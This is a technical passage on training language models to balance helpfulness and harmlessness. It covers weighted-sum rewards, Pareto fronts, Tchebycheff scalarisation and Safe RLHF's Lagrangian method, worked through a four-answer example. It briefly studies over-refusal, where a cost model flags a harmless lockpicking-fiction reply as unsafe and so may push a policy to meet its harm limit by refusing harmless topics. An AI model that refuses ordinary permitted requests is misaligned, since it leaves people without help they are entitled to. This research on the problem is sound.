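| 0.25 | 0.4% | 19.9% | 25.6% | 54.1% | 2.4 | 8.7 |
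| 0.5 | 9.1% | 66.9% | 14.9% | 9.1% | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| 0.75 | 48.9% | 48.9% | 1.9% | 0.3% | 8.9 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 88.0% | 11.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 9.8 | 0.7 |

The averages now move along a smooth curve as $w$ rises, and even the hedged answer appears about a quarter of the time when $w$ is near 0.3.

This smoothness lowers the raw scores. At $w = 0.5$ the policy averages 6.7 for helpfulness and 6.1 for harmlessness. A mixture of only B and C with the same helpfulness would average 6.6 for harmlessness, so it dominates the trained policy, which sits slightly inside the front on a plot of raw scores. But the mixture's divergence from the reference is 0.94, compared with 0.40 for the trained policy. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) and *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) both include the penalty in each objective, and by that measure no policy dominates $\pi_w$.

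With a smaller $\beta$, the jumps return. The odds of B against C in this example are $e^{(12w-4)/\beta}$, where $12w-4$ is the gap between their weighted scores. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds rise from 1:9 to 9:1 as $w$ goes from 0.315 to 0.352. A developer who trained models at $w = 0.3$ and $w = 0.4$ would get one that gives the partial answer 2% of the time and another that gives it more than 99.9% of the time.

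### Whether a sweep of the weights recovers the front

Sweeping through all the weights in a weighted sum should find the whole Pareto front if the region of average helpfulness and harmlessness scores that policies can achieve is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Each point on the front then has a straight line that touches the region there and leaves the rest of it on one side. The slope of that line corresponds to a weight for which the point maximises the weighted sum. *Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning and Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2021) notes that if the region has a dent, a weighted sum can miss the points in the dent.

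*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves the convex case for reinforcement learning with finitely many situations and actions. When policies may act at random, the region is a convex polytope (a shape with flat sides and corners), and the policies that maximise some weighted sum with positive weights are exactly the Pareto-optimal ones. Zhong and colleagues extend the argument to language models. The conclusion holds in practice only if policies can mix answers at random, the model can represent the mixtures, training finds the optimum, and the developer tries enough weights.

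**Random mixing.** Language models normally sample their responses, so they can mix different answers to the same prompt. A model that always outputs its most probable response can't, and Qiu and colleagues show that weighted sums can then miss Pareto-optimal policies, as they miss D without mixtures. In practice the loss may be small, because developers average scores over many prompts, and the weight at which the best answer changes from a refusal to a partial answer will differ between prompts. As $w$ rises, the model changes its answers to a few prompts at a time, so the averages move gradually even if its answer to each prompt is never random.

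Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoHqD*, object that the front may be concave. On a concave front, only the two endpoints can achieve the highest weighted score, so no weight selects any compromise between them. They add that very different responses can receive the same weighted score. Among the four answers, for example, the full answer and the refusal both score 5 at $w = 0.5$.

A policy that can mix its answers has no concave front on average scores, because choosing randomly between the endpoints of a concave section beats any compromise inside it. When two answers score equally, the effect depends on how the developer uses the scores. In the table above, the policy trained at $w = 0.5$ gives A and C equally often, but it gives B much more often than either, so the tie does little harm. If A and C were the only answers available, the policy would fully comply half the time and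 refuse the other half, which few developers would want.

The objection is much stronger when choosing example responses for a model to imitate, which is the task Gu and colleagues address. Each example is a fixed text, so a developer who ranks examples by weighted score will never put a hedged answer first, and may put full answers and refusals in the same training set. Gu and colleagues' method draws a line from the best possible pair of scores in a direction set by the preference, and picks the Pareto-optimal examples nearest that line. With preferences of 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.7 for harmlessness, D is the nearest of the four answers. They report better results than five other methods on two tasks, but their method also trains on small sets of selected examples, which could account for some of the gain.

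Zhong and colleagues assume that the model can represent any distribution over responses, and they consider this assumption easy to satisfy. It probably is for a single prompt. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it can mix a refusal with a partial answer by splitting its probability between them at the first token where they differ. A developer can also keep two models and pick one at random for each request, which requires no extra capacity in either model.

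The proof has a small gap here that does not affect its conclusion. It treats the KL penalty on a mixture as the average of the penalties on its parts, when it can be lower and is never higher. With the uniform reference above, always giving B has a divergence of 1.39, as does always giving C, while choosing between them with equal probability has a divergence of 0.69. Mixtures are therefore at least as good as the proof requires.

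The assumption is less safe over many prompts, because one set of parameters has to produce the right mixture for all of them. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) shows that when linear models with limited capacity are trained on several tasks at once, weighted sums cannot in general reach every Pareto-optimal point. Those models give fixed predictions and do not mix, so the result doesn't transfer directly to language models, but it does mean that convexity depends on the model. The same paper notes that weighted sums still work well on modern neural networks, and calls for a theory to explain why.

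**Finding the optimum** is probably the weakest step in the argument. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) proves that its training method reaches a Pareto stationary point, where no small change to the parameters improves every objective at once. Every Pareto-optimal model satisfies this condition under ordinary smoothness assumptions, but worse models can satisfy it too. For example, reinforcement learning can only reinforce responses that the model produces, so a model that gives the hedged answer almost every time has little chance to learn that B and C score better.

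The reference policy limits the outcome even when training is perfect. Suppose it refuses (C) half the time and gives the partial answer (B) once in 10,000 attempts. At $w = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the best policy raises the odds of B against C from 1 in 5,000 to only about 1 in 680. On the risky prompts in the previous section, 64 samples yielded hardly any responses that were both safe and useful. Changing the weight will do little on such prompts unless the developer also lowers $\beta$ or adds better examples.

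An experiment by Zhong and colleagues suggests that real training runs fall short of the optimum. Using BeaverTails and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, they trained 11 models with RLHF, one for each weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Researchers commonly treat such a set as the upper bound on performance. A single model that takes the weight as an input produced a better and smoother front. If all 11 models had reached their optimum, no other model could have achieved a higher penalised score at any of those weights. However, the plot shows raw rewards, without the penalty, so the single model could also look better because it drifted further from the reference model.

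With a newer Llama model, Zhong and colleagues obtained smooth, convex fronts across three seeds and noted that the shape matched the theory. A convex shape is weak evidence that the sweep found the whole front. Exact maximisers of weighted sums always lie on the boundary of the region's convex hull, so they would form a convex curve even if the region had a dent. The dent would appear as a gap between neighbouring points.

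A coarse sweep of weights loses little if the developer cares only about the weighted score. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 10 and the developer trains at every tenth, so that any intended weight is within 0.05 of a trained one. Moving the weight by 0.05 changes the difference between two policies' weighted scores by at most 0.05 times 20, so the nearest trained policy gives up at most one point. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) prove a more general bound in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, where any shortfall in training adds to the error. They also warn that evenly spaced weights are too coarse near 0 and 1. A user who wants weights of 0.95 and 0.05 has to accept 0.9 and 0.1, which doubles the weight on the second goal.

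A near-optimal weighted score does not guarantee a full choice of trade-offs, though. In the four-answer example without a penalty, consider three policies: one always gives A, one always gives B and one always gives C. For every possible weight, at least one of them is exactly optimal, but none offers a developer a trade-off between B and C.

### What a weight means

A weight of $w$ sets an exchange rate at which one point of helpfulness is worth $w/(1-w)$ points of harmlessness. Moving from C to B gains 8 points of helpfulness and loses 4 of harmlessness, so the policy makes that move once $w/(1-w)$ exceeds 1/2, or equivalently once $w$ exceeds 1/3. Moving from B to A loses three points of harmlessness for each point of helpfulness gained, so the policy makes that move once $w$ exceeds 3/4. Under a limit on harm, the Lagrange multiplier sets a similar exchange rate, but the algorithm adjusts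 it during training.

Different exchange rates can lead to the same point on the front, and a single rate can leave many points tied. Every weight between 1/3 and 3/4 leads to B, a corner of the front. The front is straight between corners, and at $w = 1/3$ every mixture of B and C has the same weighted score. Qiu and colleagues give a simpler case with two actions that score (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). Every mixture is Pareto optimal, but all mixtures tie at equal weights, and any other weight selects one of the two pure actions. The weighted sum can therefore reach every mixture in principle, but the developer cannot select a particular one by setting the weight. A KL penalty removes the ties by giving each weight a single best policy, but a small change in weight still moves that policy a long way along stretches of the front that were nearly straight.

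Jiang and colleagues calculate how quickly. For a single prompt, with the KL penalty counted in both objectives, the point moves along the front at a speed of

$$v(w) = \frac{\sqrt{w^2 + (1-w)^2}}{\beta}\; \mathrm{Var}_{\pi_w}\big(r_H - r_S\big)$$

The variance is large when the policy splits its probability between answers that favour opposite goals, and small when it puts most of its probability on one answer. In the four-answer example with $\beta = 1$, the variance is about 5 at $w = 0$, 29 at $w = 1/3$ and 7 at $w = 1$. Equal steps in the weight therefore change behaviour by unequal amounts. Measured on the raw scores, the distances between consecutive points in the earlier table are 2.2, 5.0, 3.7 and 2.6.

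Jiang and colleagues found the same unevenness in a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which they trained to summarise Reddit posts with one reward for quality and another for factual accuracy. With evenly spaced weights, the largest gap between neighbouring models was 5.9 times the smallest. Choosing the weights based on the estimated shape of the front reduced the ratio to 2.9, though this figure varied widely between batches of test prompts.

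The meaning of a weight also depends on the units of the scores. Suppose someone doubles all the harmlessness scores in the example. The answers and their order on each goal stay the same, but the switch from C to B moves from $w = 1/3$ to 1/2, and the switch from B to A moves from 3/4 to 6/7. Larger scores also weaken the KL penalty relative to the rewards, since $\beta$ stays the same. By contrast, Zhong and colleagues prove that adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged, because the constant cancels in the normalisation.

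Reward models trained on comparisons have no natural common unit. Bradley-Terry scores spread out more on a goal where annotators are more consistent. If annotators agree more about harm than about helpfulness, equal weights will favour harmlessness for that reason alone. Kim and colleagues note that someone who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may choose weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and be surprised by the resulting model. In the four-answer example, those weights are exactly at the point where the model switches from the partial answer to the full one.

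He and Maghsudi list sensitivity to the weights among their main objections to weighted sums. They trained GPT-2, a small older model, to write film reviews with rewards for positive sentiment and for length. Across eight runs, fixed weights balanced the two rewards poorly, while their method, which recalculates the weights during training, improved both. Sentiment and length have no common unit, so mismatched scales could explain some of the difficulty.

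Developers who use a single overall preference label still train with some weighting of the goals, even if nobody chose it. Zhong and colleagues show that when annotators weigh the goals differently, training on their combined rewards is the same as training with the average of their weights. Suppose half the annotators put a weight of 0.2 on helpfulness and the other half 0.9. The first group would choose the refusal and the second the full answer, but the average weight is 0.55, so the model gives the partial answer, which may be a sensible compromise but is neither group's first choice. This result is exact only if the developer averages the annotators' own reward functions, and a single reward model fitted to their pooled comparisons only approximates it.

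### Non-linear alternatives

Tchebycheff scalarisation replaces the sum with a rule about the goal that is furthest behind. Let $h(\pi)$ and $s(\pi)$ be a policy's average scores, and $h^*$ and $s^*$ the best scores that any policy could reach on each goal alone. Leaving out a small constant, training minimises

$$\max\big\{\, w\,(h^* - h(\pi)),\;\; (1-w)\,(s^* - s(\pi)) \,\big\}$$

In the four-answer example, both ideals are 10. At $w = 0.3$, the larger weighted shortfall is 7 for A, 2.8 for B, 3 for C and 2.1 for D, so a model restricted to one fixed answer would now give D, the hedged answer. D has the smallest such shortfall for every weight between 1/6 and 4/11. Qiu and colleagues prove that the rule can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, whether or not policies can mix.

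If the policy can mix answers, the rule again does not select D. At $w = 0.3$ it selects a mixture of 58% B and 42% C, which averages 4.6 for helpfulness and 7.7 for harmlessness and has a worst shortfall of only 1.6. A different weight gives a different mixture, so the developer can select a particular point on a flat stretch. Mixing two answers is always enough to reach such a point. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, for any rule whose score always rises when one goal improves and the others stay the same, the best policy mixes at most as many deterministic policies as there are goals.

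A developer who wants the hedged answer itself has to apply the rule to each answer before averaging. The shortfall is then always 2.1 for D but averages 2.9 for the mixture, because B and C each score badly on one goal. OpenAI's safe-completion reward, the product of the two scores, is also computed for each answer separately, but it would be higher for B than for D.

The Tchebycheff rule counts only the worse shortfall, so at $w = 0.3$ an answer with scores of 3 and 9 would tie with D, even though it is better. Replacing the maximum with a smooth approximation removes such ties. The maximum is also hard to optimise directly, so Qiu and colleagues turn it into a repeated weighted sum that keeps shifting weight towards the goal that is furthest behind.

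In the one direct comparison on helpfulness and harmlessness, the Tchebycheff rule brought no benefit. Zhong and colleagues trained two Llama models on BeaverTails with DPO, using either a weighted sum or the Tchebycheff rule. They compared the resulting fronts by hypervolume, the area of the plot that a set of models dominates. The weighted sum reached 0.322 and 0.337 on the two models, and the Tchebycheff rule reached 0.317 and 0.334. The weighted sum's points were also more evenly spaced. The differences in hypervolume are too small to show that the weighted sum is better, but they don't suggest that it missed a large part of the front.

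Meta used a simpler non-linear rule for its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the company trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It trained the safety model on its own safety data, the harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF, and helpfulness data, which made up about a tenth of the mixture. Meta switched between the two scores instead of adding them. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was marked as safety-related or the response scored below a safety threshold, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

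On a marked prompt, this rule ignores helpfulness, so the refusal wins in the four-answer example. On an unmarked prompt with a threshold of 5, the full answer fails and receives its safety score of 0, the other three receive their helpfulness scores, and the partial answer wins with 8. If the threshold is raised to 7, the partial answer also fails, but it still wins because its safety score of 6 is higher than the hedged answer's helpfulness score of 3. The threshold only decides which score to use, so the model can still prefer a response that falls below it. This rarely happens with a low threshold, since any response that fails also has a low reward.

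## Maximising helpfulness under a limit on harm

Meta's threshold for Llama 2 only determined which score was used. A developer may instead want to set a limit on harm for the finished model and train the most helpful policy that stays within it. The developer then has to decide how much harm is acceptable, rather than how many points of helpfulness a point of harmlessness is worth. Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which was to their knowledge the first method to bring this approach from reinforcement learning to RLHF.

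### The constrained problem

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually describe such a problem as a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process has states, actions, rules for how each action changes the state, and a reward. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with a threshold. A policy is feasible if its expected total of each cost is at or below that cost's threshold. The aim is to find the feasible policy with the highest expected reward.

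For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The reward model and the cost model score only complete responses, so the reward and cost are both zero for every token except the last.

Ideally, no response to any prompt would have a cost above zero, the line between safe and unsafe. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, note that this is hard to achieve with a neural network, because the limit would apply to every possible response. Like most researchers after them, Dai and colleagues limit the average cost instead:

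$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le 0, \qquad J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big], \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[c_\psi(x,y)\big] + d$$

The number $d$ sets how strict the limit is. With $d = 0$ the average cost must be at most 0, and with $d = 3$ it must be at most −3. Because the limit applies to an average, very safe responses can offset harmful ones.

### A price on harm

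The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a price. It combines the two averages into one objective, with a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\, J_C(\pi)$$

The problem can be viewed as a game against an opponent who sees the policy and then picks $\lambda$ to make $L$ as low as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, $J_C$ is positive, and the opponent can lower $L$ without bound by raising $\lambda$. If the policy stays within the limit, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which makes $L$ equal to $J_R$. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the most helpful one within the limit.

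In practice it is easier to reverse the order, finding the best policy for a given $\lambda$ and then adjusting $\lambda$. Both orders give the same best value if policies can mix responses freely and at least one policy stays strictly within the limit (Slater's condition). A policy that refuses everything would usually satisfy this condition. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, point out that this reasoning applies to probability distributions over responses. It depends on the problem being concave, which is no longer true when the problem is written in terms of a neural network's parameters.

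For a given $\lambda$, the constant $d$ has no effect on which policy is best, so training simply uses $r - \lambda c$ as its reward. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ changes nothing essential and gives

$$\frac{r - \lambda c}{1+\lambda} = w\,r + (1-w)(-c), \qquad w = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

If $-c$ is the harmlessness score, this is an ordinary weighted sum. The only difference in constrained training is that the algorithm chooses the weight and keeps changing it until the policy meets the limit.

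### The limit in the four-answer example

Suppose the developer in the four-answer example wants the highest average helpfulness with an average harmlessness of at least 7, and uses no KL penalty. The partial answer, B, scores 8 for helpfulness and 6 for harmlessness, one point below the minimum. The refusal, C, scores 0 for helpfulness and 10 for harmlessness, three points above it. The best policy gives B three-quarters of the time and C one-quarter of the time, which averages 6 for helpfulness and 7 for harmlessness. An equal mixture of B and the hedged answer, D, also meets the minimum but averages only 5.5 for helpfulness.

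If harmlessness has weight $\lambda$, an answer's score is its helpfulness plus $\lambda$ times its harmlessness. B scores $8 + 6\lambda$ and C scores $10\lambda$, so they tie at $\lambda = 2$. At that weight, both score 20, D scores 19 and the full answer scores 10. The weight also measures how much average helpfulness falls when the limit rises by one point. If the developer raises the limit from 7 to 8, the best policy gives B only half the time, and average helpfulness falls from 6 to 4.

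A $\lambda$ of 2 corresponds to a weight of 1/3. B, C and all their mixtures have the same weighted sum at that weight, so the limit on harm is needed to select the three-to-one mixture.

Setting a limit also solves the problem of mismatched units. Doubling both the harmlessness scores and the limit lowers the right $\lambda$ to 1 and leaves the policy unchanged.

### Why λ can oscillate

The tie also makes the solution hard to reach. Suppose an algorithm finds the best policy for the current $\lambda$, then raises $\lambda$ by 0.1 for each point that average harmlessness is below the limit, or lowers it by 0.1 for each point above. When $\lambda$ is below 2, the best policy always gives B and is one point below the limit, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.1. When $\lambda$ is above 2, the best policy always gives C and is three points above the limit, so $\lambda$ falls by 0.3. Starting from 1.75,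 $\lambda$ goes to 1.85, 1.95, 2.05 and back to 1.75, and the cycle repeats forever.

In each four-step cycle, the policy gives B at three steps and C at one. The average over the cycle is exactly the right mixture, but no individual policy is. A developer who stops training and releases the latest model gets one that either breaks the limit or always refuses. Li and colleagues raise this as a general problem, because standard methods of this kind guarantee convergence only for the average over training, while developers deploy the last model.

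A KL penalty dampens the cycle because it makes the policy move gradually from B to C as $\lambda$ rises. Suppose the algorithm maximises helpfulness plus $\lambda$ times harmlessness minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, and the reference policy gives all four answers equally often. Then $\lambda$ settles when its step size is below about $2\beta/3$, so a step size of 0.1 requires a $\beta$ above about 0.15.

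Real training is less stable than this because the algorithm only moves the policy a small step towards the best one before each change in $\lambda$. While the policy is still adjusting, $\lambda$ keeps rising and can overshoot. In a simple example by Li and colleagues, two sets of variables that adjust to each other in this way spiral away from the solution, however small the steps.

### A cost model with a fixed zero

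Dai and colleagues used the annotation scheme of BeaverTails and trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness rankings. For the cost model, they added the safety labels to the usual comparison loss. Let $y_+$ be the response that annotators ranked as more harmful and $y_-$ the other, and let $s$ be +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The cost model minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_C(\psi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(c_\psi(y_+) - c_\psi(y_-)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_+\,c_\psi(y_+)\big) + \log\sigma\big(s_-\,c_\psi(y_-)\big)\big]$$

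The first term ranks responses by harm, as in any Bradley-Terry model. The second pushes the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. Dai and colleagues explain the second term as a comparison between each response and an imaginary one that lies on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. The safety label gives the result of this comparison. On this scale, a response with a cost of −3 has a predicted 5% chance of being unsafe.

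Training on safety labels made the cost model much better at telling safe responses from unsafe ones. When Dai and colleagues trained a model on the first round's harmlessness comparisons alone, it predicted 69.5% of held-out comparisons correctly but only 55.4% of safety labels, and its scores for safe and unsafe responses overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them. Adding the label term raised these figures to 74.5% and 95.6%. The cost models for the second and third rounds predicted about 85% of the labels correctly.

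Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that this loss has a structural flaw because comparing two safe responses raises the cost of the slightly worse one. Since $k$ responses to a prompt yield $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ labels, the researchers expect the comparisons to overwhelm the labels and push the costs of some safe responses above zero.

This argument assumes each label is counted once, but the formula above counts both labels again in every pair, so the two terms grow at the same rate. If the highest-scoring safe response reaches zero, the labels push its score down at least as strongly as the comparisons push it up. Minimising the loss therefore doesn't in itself push the scores of safe responses above zero.

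Pandit and colleagues' other criticism is harder to dismiss because it rests on the cost model's actual mistakes. In one example, a writer asks how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the response says that this is impossible without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. The Safe RLHF cost model scored this response as unsafe, which Pandit and colleagues attribute to the model's sensitivity to alarming words. Training against such a model can push a policy away from harmless topics, so the policy may meet its limit partly through over-refusal.

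### Updating the policy and the price in turn

Safe RLHF trains the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that restricts how far the policy can move in one update. As training goes on, the policy writes responses, both models score them, and the algorithm keeps a moving average of the cost. This average, plus $d$, serves as the estimate of $J_C$. The algorithm then alternates between updating the policy and updating the multiplier, which follows the rule

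$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C(\pi_k)$$

The logarithm keeps $\lambda$ positive, so harm is always penalised. It also makes the size of each change depend on $\lambda$. With the first round's learning rate, $\alpha = 0.01$, an average cost one point above the limit raises $\lambda$ by about 1% per update when $\lambda$ is 1 and by about 4% when $\lambda$ is 4. When $\lambda$ is 0.1, the increase is only 0.1%, so a very small multiplier responds slowly if the model becomes harmful again. The moving average smooths differences between batches of prompts, but it also delays the response, which can make an overshoot worse.

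Dai and colleagues divide the policy's objective by $1+\lambda$, so that a high price on harm does not make the updates larger. They also charge half of the KL penalty to the reward and half to the cost. After the division, the policy faces

$$\frac{r - \lambda c}{1+\lambda} \;-\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

The penalty keeps the same strength relative to the weighted score for any $\lambda$. They used $\beta = 0.1$, for an effective coefficient of 0.05. During reinforcement learning, they also kept training the model to imitate the examples in its original instruction data.

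If these updates settle at a positive $\lambda$, the policy is the best one for a weight of $1/(1+\lambda)$ and a KL coefficient of 0.05. A developer who knew this value of $\lambda$ in advance could train the same policy with a fixed weight. The main practical benefit of the Lagrangian is that it finds the weight during training.

### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, whose responses to their evaluation prompts were about evenly split between harmful and harmless. They ran the whole procedure three times and called the resulting models Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. In each round they generated responses with the latest model, had crowdworkers annotate them, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the policy. The settings and the data changed from round to round:

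| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost ($-d$) | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Learning rate for λ (α) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| New red-teaming prompts | 0 | 464 | 636 |
| Response pairs annotated | 31,335 | 30,523 | 33,300 |
| Pairs with two unsafe responses | 44% | 21% | 6% |

The final model, Beaver-v3, was much better than the first, Alpaca-7B, on both goals. Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful, and 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. When human judges compared the models directly, Beaver-v3's Elo rating, which is computed from wins and losses, was 363.86 points higher for helpfulness and 237.98 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, these gaps mean that people would prefer Beaver-v3 about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains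 were 244.91 and 268.31 points, so the improvement in helpfulness was much smaller than with human judges.

The Lagrangian is only one part of the three-round programme that produced these gains. Each round added roughly 30,000 newly annotated pairs, and from the second round on, researchers attacked the latest model and added prompts that exposed its weaknesses. Each round also used the previous round's model as its reference policy, which let the policy drift further from Alpaca-7B than a single round would have allowed. Training on a plain weighted sum with the same new data might also have produced large gains.

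The evaluation may also favour the later models, since it included held-out prompts from the same red-teaming. Another part covered the 14 categories of harm, so the results give little evidence of how often Beaver-v3 refuses ordinary requests.

Dai and colleagues interpret the third round as showing the multiplier's effect. The model was already safe enough by then, and training mainly raised its helpfulness while most responses stayed harmless, as measured by their reward and cost models. A falling $\lambda$ would produce this pattern, though new helpfulness data could have contributed.

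In a narrower experiment, Dai and colleagues used only the first round's responses. Crowdworkers gave each pair a single overall preference, and the researchers trained a policy on these preferences with ordinary RLHF. Helpfulness improved notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. The two methods used the same responses but different labels and training objectives, so this comparison can't show which difference mattered more.

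Crowdworkers agreed on 69.00% of the helpfulness rankings and 66.53% of the safety rankings, compared with 61.65% of the single overall rankings. Dai and colleagues also checked a sample themselves, and agreed with the crowdworkers on at least 90% of the separate rankings but less than 80% of the single ones. Separate questions are probably easier to answer, but the higher agreement between crowdworkers may not be reliable. In BeaverTails, which used the same scheme, annotators agreed on the separate rankings only about as often as Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed on the single ranking.

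### The comparison with seven fixed weights

Dai and colleagues tested the Lagrangian most directly by replacing it with a fixed weight, training models on the reward $r - \nu c$ with $\nu$ set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 then compared each model's responses with Alpaca-7B's. Dai and colleagues report that the two lowest and three highest settings over-optimised one goal at the expense of the other. The moderate settings, 1 and 2, improved on both goals, but by less than Safe RLHF did. They conclude that adjusting the balance during training works better than fixing it.

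In theory, some fixed weight should do just as well. If the attainable region is convex, the constrained optimum also maximises some weighted sum, and with a KL penalty it is the only policy that does. In the four-answer example, with a uniform reference policy and a KL coefficient of 1 on the weighted score, a weight of about 0.42 gives average harmlessness of 7 and average helpfulness of 5.4. Constrained training with the same effective penalty would reach the same policy, with $\lambda$ at about 1.4. So if Safe RLHF did beat every weight tested, either real training departed from the theory or the experiment missed the right weight.

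The seven settings form a coarse grid, with weights on helpfulness of 0.99, 0.67, 0.50, 0.33, 0.17, 0.09 and 0.01. In the four-answer example without a KL penalty, they would produce the full answer once, the partial answer twice, a tie between B and C once and the refusal three times. None of them reliably gives the three-to-one mixture. Dai and colleagues may have missed the best weight in the same way, perhaps between $\nu = 1$ and $\nu = 2$ or just outside that range.

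But a coarse grid can't fully explain the result. If both were on the same front, a model trained with the wrong weight should be worse than Safe RLHF on one goal and better on the other. The models at $\nu = 1$ and $\nu = 2$ were reportedly inferior overall, which suggests that they were below the front, at least as GPT-4 judged it.

The theory concerns average scores from the reward and cost models, but the comparison used GPT-4's judgments. A model trained with too high a weight on harm may keep lowering its cost score, and losing helpfulness, long after GPT-4's judgments of its safety stop improving. It could then be on the Pareto front according to the cost model but below it according to GPT-4. Together with a coarse grid, this could account for the whole result. The change of evaluator could not explain a gap between Safe RLHF and a fully trained model with exactly the right weight,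 because the two would be the same policy and any evaluator would score them alike.

Neither method is likely to have reached its optimum, since each run consists of a limited number of PPO updates. How close a run gets depends on details such as the strength of the KL penalty. Safe RLHF divides its objective by $1+\lambda$, but the formula for the fixed-weight reward has no such division. If Dai and colleagues used that reward unscaled with the full penalty of 0.1, the effective KL coefficient would have been $0.1/(1+\nu)$. That is 0.05 at $\nu = 1$, the same as in Safe RLHF, but only about 0.001 at $\nu = 100$, which would have let the policy drift much further and exploit errors in the cost model. This mismatch could have hurt the models with high weights, but it would not explain the result at $\nu = 1$.

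**A multiplier that changes during training.** Varying $\lambda$ may itself be useful. A large weight on harm early on could teach the model to stop giving harmful answers, and a smaller weight later could let it recover helpfulness. When a neural network is trained for a limited time, the final policy depends on the path $\lambda$ takes, so this sequence could lead to a better model than any constant weight. This would be an advantage of Safe RLHF, but it would come from the order of training, and the theory of constrained optimisation does not predict it.

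The comparison is fairly good evidence that the Lagrangian can find a better balance in one run than a developer would find by trying seven widely spaced weights, but weak evidence that constrained training reaches trade-offs that no fixed weight can. The Lagrangian also still needs tuning. The developer has to choose $d$, the starting $\lambda$ and its learning rate, and Dai and colleagues changed all three between the first and second rounds.

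Researchers could resolve much of this by taking the value at which $\lambda$ settled in a Safe RLHF run and training new models with $\lambda$ fixed at that value, keeping the KL penalty, the scaling and the data the same. If several of these runs matched Safe RLHF, that would mean the original grid had missed the right weight, whereas consistently worse results would mean that adjusting $\lambda$ during training had helped.

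### What later papers add

Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026 has concentrated on changing the limit or the algorithm that enforces it, and none of it seems to have rerun the seven-weight comparison. For example, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) aims to provide a formal guarantee, which Safe RLHF lacks, on how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's parameters unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text.

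Pandit and colleagues come closest to testing whether the multiplier needs to change. Their method penalises harm at a fixed rate, but only when the average cost exceeds the limit. People preferred its responses in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. This suggests that good results do not require a changing multiplier. But Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model with a classifier trained only on safety labels, which may account for some or all of the improvement. Their method also differs from using a fixed weight, because the penalty drops to zero once the policy is within the limit.

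Du and colleagues learn $\lambda$ during training but use a form of DPO instead of PPO. They report that their method did better than SACPO, an earlier DPO-based method that needs the right $\lambda$ in advance, and about as well as P-SACPO, a variant of SACPO. A method with a preset $\lambda$ can therefore perform similarly to one that learns it. However, the methods also use different training losses, so the comparison does not show what learning $\lambda$ contributes.

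Other experiments test only whether training converges. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat constrained training as a game between the policy and the worst-case multiplier. They fine-tuned a small model, Pythia-70m, on 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the training objective behaved as their convergence theory predicted. Stable training is useful to a developer who plans to release the model from the last training step, but it does not show that this model is better than one trained with a well-chosen fixed weight.

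## Kinds of harm limit and simpler ways to enforce them

Safe RLHF limits the average harm score of a policy's responses and adjusts λ, the weight on harm, during training to meet that limit. Later methods change one of these two choices. Some limit a different quantity, because an average reveals little about the worst responses. Others keep the limit on the average but calculate λ before training or replace λ with a fixed penalty.

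### Average and per-response limits

In the four-answer example without a KL penalty, the best policy with an average harmlessness of at least 7 has an average helpfulness of 6. However, three-quarters of its responses are partial answers, which score only 6 for harmlessness. If every response must score at least 7 for harmlessness, only the hedged answer and the refusal qualify, so the best policy always gives the hedged answer and helpfulness falls to 3.

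A limit on average harm takes less compute to enforce, but it can miss rare, severe harm. Suppose one policy's responses all have a harm score of −3, while another's score −4 in 99 cases out of 100 and +96 in the other. Both average −3, so a limit on the average can't distinguish them.

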